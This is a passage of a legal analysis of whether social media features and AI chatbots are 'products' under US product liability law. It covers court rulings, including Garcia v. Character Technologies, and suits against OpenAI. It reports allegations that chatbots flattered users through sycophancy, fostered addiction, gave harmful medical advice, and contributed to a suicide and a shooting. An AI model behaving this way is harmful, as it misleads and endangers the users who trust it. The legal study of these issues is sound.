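Only the first three rows include a comparison with a physical object. For the other four, Gonzalez Rogers relied almost entirely on the distinction between design and content. That distinction explains why the information exception does not apply, but it does not show that a feature resembles tangible property. A bank's procedure for closing an account is also content-agnostic, but it is part of a service. She distinguished the bank example by noting that social media customers close their accounts without help from employees, but many banks now let customers do the same online.

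Another problem with Gonzalez Rogers's physical comparisons is that they are mostly about function, while the Section 19 test concerns distribution and use. A medicine bottle with a bad lock is a defective product because the bottle is a product. Nobody distributes a missing age check, so it has to be a defect in something larger. Gonzalez Rogers called the features "product components" but declined to say that the platforms they belong to are products.

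Still, her feature-by-feature method has advantages over applying one label to a whole platform. Facebook publishes speech, carries private messages and runs a sign-up system, and a flaw in the sign-up system may have little to do with the rest. The Sixth Circuit had reasoned similarly about video cassettes. Her method also keeps a company from avoiding liability for a badly designed control just because speech appears elsewhere in the app.

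Gonzalez Rogers first held that Section 230 barred the claim about default time limits, but then listed it among the claims that were not barred and found that the limits were products. She gave no explanation, and the second treatment looks like a mistake. If Section 230 bars a claim, the claim fails whether or not the feature is a product, so the safer reading is that only the claim about optional limits survived.

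After finding that the case involved products, she readily concluded that the companies owed their users a duty to design those products with reasonable care and to warn of risks. She did not extend that duty to protecting children from adult predators, because the plaintiffs had alleged only that the companies encouraged children to use the platforms while knowing that predators used them too. She considered that allegation too general but let the plaintiffs try again. She gave little weight to the scooter rental decision that Kuhl had relied on, because that decision depended on a California statute.

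### The question about recommendation algorithms

Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether a recommendation algorithm is a product, because the claims about those algorithms had already failed under Section 230. Her order is therefore not authority for either answer.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers had also decided *Estate of B.H. v. Netflix* (2022), in which the plaintiffs alleged that Netflix had recommended a show involving suicide to a girl who later killed herself. They blamed both the show and Netflix's targeted recommendation system. Gonzalez Rogers relied on *Winter* to dismiss the product claim, because without the show there would have been no claim. In 2023 she distinguished *Netflix* because the new plaintiffs blamed the design of the platforms rather than one particular program.

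On that reasoning, the answer could depend on the injury. The social media plaintiffs alleged that algorithms sent depressed children one video about suicide after another and kept children online compulsively. The first allegation resembles *Netflix* because the harm depends on what the videos show. The second might be content-agnostic, at least for a child who lost sleep and would have stayed up watching any videos that held her attention.

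Appellate courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects recommendations. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a divided panel of New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, considered suits over the racist shooting at a Buffalo grocery store in May 2022, in which a teenager killed ten people. Survivors and relatives of the victims alleged that recommendation algorithms had addicted him to social media and fed him racist material. The majority was willing to assume that the platforms were products, but held that Section 230 barred the claims. It thought the suits were plainly about content, because nobody could plausibly say that the teenager would have committed the murders if he had become addicted to cat videos.

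The plaintiffs had asked the court to follow *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit reached the opposite result on Section 230. TikTok's algorithm had put a "Blackout Challenge" video on a child's main page, and she died attempting the challenge. The Third Circuit relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court majority described selecting and arranging other people's posts as expressive activity. The Third Circuit concluded that TikTok's recommendations were therefore its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover because it protects companies only for content that others provide.

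*Anderson* removes one obstacle for plaintiffs but makes two others harder to overcome. If a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects it and that speech is not a product, as in *Winter*. TikTok had not raised the First Amendment in *Anderson*, but the companies in *Patterson* did. The Fourth Department majority concluded that Section 230 protected the companies if the recommendations were other people's speech, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own.

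The constitutional half of that argument is less secure. The majority admitted that the Supreme Court's remarks in *Moody* were dicta, and the justices expressly did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave. The majority answered that the plaintiffs had not alleged such a feed, because they alleged that the companies chose material to maximize the gunman's engagement. But an algorithm that maximizes engagement may do little except respond to behavior, so the exception could cover many real feeds.

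The dissenters in *Patterson* would have let the suits proceed and held that social media platforms are products in New York. They relied on the factors the state's highest court uses to decide whether a seller must warn of a danger, including the seller's control over the design, how standardized the product is, and the seller's superior knowledge of its dangers. They found the platforms "uniform for all users", which is nearly the reverse of Kuhl's view. They also cited Gonzalez Rogers as having concluded that platforms are products, though she had concluded this only about particular features.

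On November 23, 2026, New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal 4–3. *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (Peltz, 2026) reports that the claims against Meta, Alphabet and Reddit failed because the plaintiffs had not shown that the gunman's acts were a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how the companies designed and ran their platforms. The court used different reasoning for the other companies. *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims* (WXXI News, 2026) describes questions of corporate liability and free expression as unresolved.

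This matters for the 2023 order because Gonzalez Rogers applied New York law to the strict liability claims, and New York's highest court has the final word on that law. The foreseeability ruling doesn't contradict her treatment of features as products. It probably weakens the claims in her case less than those in the Buffalo case, since a company can more easily foresee that a design meant to keep children online will harm them than that it will lead a user to murder strangers.

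### Appeals from the federal litigation

No appellate court has reviewed the 2023 order. Meta asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early on the Section 230 issue, and she refused. Meta then tried to appeal her later rulings in suits by state attorneys general, school districts and local governments, arguing that Section 230 gave it a right not to face a suit at all. On August 10, 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel held in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that the statute provides only a defense to liability. A company can raise that defense on appeal after a final judgment, so the panel dismissed Meta's appeal and TikTok's. It did not decide whether Gonzalez Rogers had applied Section 230 correctly, and it noted that the 2023 ruling was "not at issue".

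The panel also noted that Gonzalez Rogers had left room to change her mind. In the later rulings, she doubted that the "novel" failure-to-warn theories could survive Section 230 and let them continue only "for now".

Critics of the Section 230 analysis have therefore had to wait. The internet law scholar Eric Goldman wrote in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"* that he "vigorously" disagreed with both the federal and the state rulings of 2023 and wondered whether they would survive appeal. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, took a position closer to the federal order in *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). It told New York's highest court that Section 230 should generally protect recommendations, but not harmful design or engineering decisions that a court can separate from publishing.

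Unless an appeal succeeds, the order governs the federal litigation, but it does not bind other judges, and Gonzalez Rogers can revise it. Its analysis of what counts as a product also does not cover every state's claims in her own case. Both sides agreed that Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia do not recognize strict product liability, so she dismissed the strict liability claims under those states' laws without addressing that question.

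## What the earlier rulings imply for chatbots

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, was the first major case to apply these rulings to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities or professionals such as therapists, in April 2023. He exchanged messages mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, spent more time alone and quit his basketball team. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, where the founders had earlier worked on similar technology.

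The defendants argued mainly that the app was a service and that the First Amendment barred every claim. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected both arguments for the time being. Florida follows the Second Restatement, which doesn't define a product, so she looked at how other courts had treated apps. She noted that they had split, since *Jacobs* called Facebook a service while the federal social media ruling allowed product claims about particular functions. She then turned to two Florida cases. In *Brookes*, the claim arose from a defect in Lyft's app, not from any idea in it. In *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), the plaintiff blamed a dating app for not checking ages and for showing the nearest users first, and a magistrate judge recommended letting the product claims proceed. That recommendation has little weight because Grindr objected to it and the parties ended the case before a district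 judge adopted it.

Conway held that Character A.I. was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia's complaints about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide concerned content. Conway counted these as complaints about design:

- The app did not confirm users' ages.
- It had no tools for reporting problems.
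- Its characters had human mannerisms, such as stuttering, saying "Uhm" and appearing to type.
- Users could not exclude indecent content.

Conway connected the design to the death by reasoning that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". This connection is loose, because almost any harm from words depends on some design choice that let the words reach the person. The parents in *Meow Media* could have said the same about games that reached a 14-year-old. Conway also went further than the 2023 ruling by accepting a claim about human mannerisms, which consist largely of words. In that ruling, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had accepted claims about age checks and reporting tools but had not considered mannerisms.

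The defendants argued that users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots write, and compared the app to video games and social media. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the AI system that generates a chatbot's text.) She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, where Barrett asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to an AI tool. Conway was "not prepared" to call the output speech at that stage, but she did not hold that it isn't speech.

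Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal the order immediately, and FIRE (2025), a free speech organization, filed a brief supporting the request. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia, so no appellate court reviewed the order and no jury decided whether the app was defective. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning but don't have to.

### A poisonous mushroom

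Suppose that a 15-year-old has spent four hours with a general-purpose chatbot that talks like a friend. The company never checked his age. He describes a mushroom he found in the woods, the chatbot tells him it is edible, and he eats it and needs a liver transplant. He could blame the wrong answer, the missing age check, or the human-like manner that led him to trust the chatbot. The earlier rulings would probably treat his product claims as follows:

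| Complaint | *Winter* | *Rodgers* | Federal social media ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Fails as information, unless a court accepts the remark about software that malfunctions | Fails as guidance or a recommendation | Fails, because the defect depends on what the words say |
| No age check | Survives the information exception, since the complaint isn't about ideas | Not a recommendation, but he must still show a resemblance to tangible property | Survives; the judge accepted the same claim |
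| Human-like manner | Probably fails as expression | Uncertain; a manner is not a recommendation, but it resembles no physical object | Uncertain; the manner is the same on every topic, but it is part of the company's own messages |

The age-check claim is the safest legally but the hardest to connect to the boy's injury, because an adult could have received the same answer and eaten the same mushroom. The boy would have to show that a working age check would have kept him off the chatbot or given him a more cautious version. In the social media cases, much of the alleged harm came from time spent on the apps, which an age check could have reduced, whereas his injury came from one sentence. The chatbot company would use the reasoning in *Netflix* to argue that without the answer there would be no claim.

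A chatbot's human-like manner is a mixed case. Its friendly phrases are closer to the company-written notifications that Gonzalez Rogers treated as speech than to a photo filter, but a fake typing indicator is easier to separate from speech. Under *Garcia*, a claim based on both would survive a motion to dismiss.

The boy might do better with a failure-to-warn claim. The *Winter* court rejected one because Putnam could not know what to warn about without checking the book. A chatbot company can test its model on mushroom questions before release, and may already know how often the model gets them wrong. Conway allowed Garcia's warning claim because Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers. The company would point to any general notice it had given that its chatbot makes mistakes, and the boy would need to argue that a more specific warning would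 have stopped him.

Under Judge Kuhl's approach in the California state-court ruling, a plaintiff suing over a chatbot would have no product liability claim, because a chatbot composes a new reply for each user and so is even less uniform than a social media feed. The plaintiff could still sue for negligence.

### Information or malfunction

Plaintiffs have already brought cases like this one. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to taper off her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

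To get around the information exception, plaintiffs can use the remark in *Winter* about software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". They then have to say what that result was, which is easy for a dose calculator. But a chatbot company can answer that it designed its model to produce useful text on any subject, that some errors are inevitable, and that the software therefore did what it was built to do. The company's marketing may undercut that answer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that it falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

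How people use the answer also matters. The chatbot in the example assessed the boy's particular mushroom and left him much less to interpret than a guidebook would, so its answer is closer to an aeronautical chart. A tapering schedule is closer still, because a patient follows its numbers directly. But the scores in *Rodgers* were also numbers, and the Third Circuit still treated them as information.

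Even if a court accepts that a wrong answer is a malfunction, one mistake doesn't prove a design defect. Under California's risk-benefit test, the jury would weigh a safer alternative, such as a chatbot that refuses to tell anyone that a wild mushroom is safe to eat. That design is feasible, but it is also a rule about what the chatbot may say, so the plaintiff would again be objecting to content.

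The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and programs used over the internet. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so European courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect in the software or just bad information.

### Separating design from output

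Eric Goldman, who also opposed the social media rulings, thinks Conway should have stopped at the first step. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that product liability covers only physical goods. He calls the line between defects in an app and ideas in an app "illusory" because nobody can discuss the defect without discussing what the app does. He also argues that design is a form of expression, and he faults Conway for ignoring *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a court in Illinois relied on the First Amendment to reject claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive.

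Goldman's argument is too broad for some features. A lawyer can explain that an app accepts any birth date without citing anything a chatbot wrote. On age checks, Goldman answered that the First Amendment forbids the government to require them online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking one, at least "until we hear otherwise". In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with sexual material, so the First Amendment does not forbid all such requirements. The ruling may not help much in a case about an ordinary chatbot, because the Texas law covered material that minors have no right to see.

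The argument is much stronger for the features at issue in the California suits against OpenAI, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs there object to these parts of the design:

- a memory that stores intimate details from earlier conversations
- human-like mannerisms that convey empathy
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to mirror and affirm whatever the user feels
- prompts that keep the conversation going
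- availability at any hour

OpenAI could end every session after three hours without controlling what the model says. Sycophancy is different, because developers produce it by training the model and it appears only in the model's words. Its danger also depends on the subject, since agreeing with a user does far more harm in a conversation about a delusion than in one about cake recipes. The plaintiffs can reply that the tendency is content-agnostic, because it exists before any conversation begins and is the same on every topic. Both descriptions are accurate, but the plaintiffs' seems better if the purpose of the information exception is to protect ideas, because a habit of agreeing with everyone doesn't express any particular idea. A court would still have to explain how a jury could judge the habit without judging the replies.

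Conway let Garcia proceed against Google as a component maker, on allegations that Google had contributed the underlying technology and helped build it into the app. Goldman also fears that this could make any company that supplies models to other developers strictly liable for what those developers build. The Florida rule that Conway applied is narrower. A component maker is liable only if the component itself is defective or the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product. In either case, the defect must have caused the harm.

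### Whose words they are

The negligence holding in *Winter*, which excused a distributor of other people's writing, should give little protection to a chatbot company, whose own system generates the text. Conway found that Character Technologies owed its users a duty of care because it had released an app whose risks it could foresee and control. The strict liability holding in *Winter* is more useful to the company because it protects expression no matter who wrote it.

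Supporters of product status have a good reply to Judge Sneed's worry that liability would make authors afraid to share their thoughts. No author composed the chatbot's sentence about the mushroom, so liability for it would not deter an author from writing another. The company's position is closer to a manufacturer's, because it distributes one model to millions of people, can test it, and can insure against its failures. It may also be impossible to trace a single bad reply to a careless decision, and courts adopted strict liability for manufactured goods because of that kind of difficulty. In a discussion of social media, SCOCAblog adds that judges created product liability law to meet the needs of each era and never limited it to one era's technology.

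FIRE replies that people do express themselves through chatbots. Developers make expressive decisions when they train and fine-tune a model, users steer it with their messages, and FIRE calls the result an "unquestionably expressive" collaboration. Goldman says more bluntly that stringing words together is the definition of speech. FIRE also warns that if the output is not speech, the government could decide what chatbots may tell people with almost no constitutional limit. This warning is probably the best argument against Conway's position, and it applies well beyond injury cases. But treating the output as speech would not end every lawsuit over it, since people can be sued for libel even though libel is speech. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative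 Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

If a chatbot's reply is the company's own speech, Section 230 becomes a weaker defense and the First Amendment a stronger one, as with recommendations after *Anderson*. A reply is more clearly the company's own speech than a recommendation is, because the chatbot writes a new sentence instead of choosing someone else's video. Character Technologies asserted its users' right to receive the text without saying who the speaker was. Goldman suspects that this left the company free to deny, in a libel case, that it is a publisher, but he thinks the company also gave up some of its best First Amendment arguments.

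The *Patterson* majority treated a recommendation as either the platform's own speech, which the First Amendment protects, or someone else's, for which Section 230 shields the platform from liability. Conway's order leaves open the possibility that a chatbot's output is nobody's speech and that neither defense applies.

### The OpenAI cases

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California in San Francisco ordered that twelve suits against OpenAI be handled together. They are officially titled product liability cases, but he did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. He paused the suits, including any challenge to the pleadings, until a coordinating judge took over. He also named a state appellate district to review the proceedings. A published decision from that court on the product question would bind trial judges across California, unlike Kuhl's ruling or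 *Neville*. Bernard and Hendrix report that lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco in October and expect them to join the group.

In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* in favor of a parallel state case, because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve all the issues (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). Both cases include strict liability claims, so state and federal judges in California could again disagree about what counts as a product.

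OpenAI has raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product most directly in Florida, where three suits concern the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In October 2026 it asked a federal court to dismiss all three. According to the summary in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, OpenAI's position is that ChatGPT is not a product, "much less a defective one", and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. In an earlier motion against one plaintiff, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow who alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting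 Suit*).

These facts are harder for plaintiffs than those in *Garcia*. If the information was accurate, then nothing malfunctioned. The victims were also strangers whom a user chose to attack. Similar claims failed for lack of foreseeability in *Meow Media* and, in November 2026, in New York's highest court. The Florida judge could therefore dismiss the suits without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on that question.

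The state attorneys general's case depends less on whether a chatbot is a product. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. A company can deceive customers about a service as easily as about a product, so this charge could go to trial even if every court agrees with OpenAI that its chatbot is not a product.
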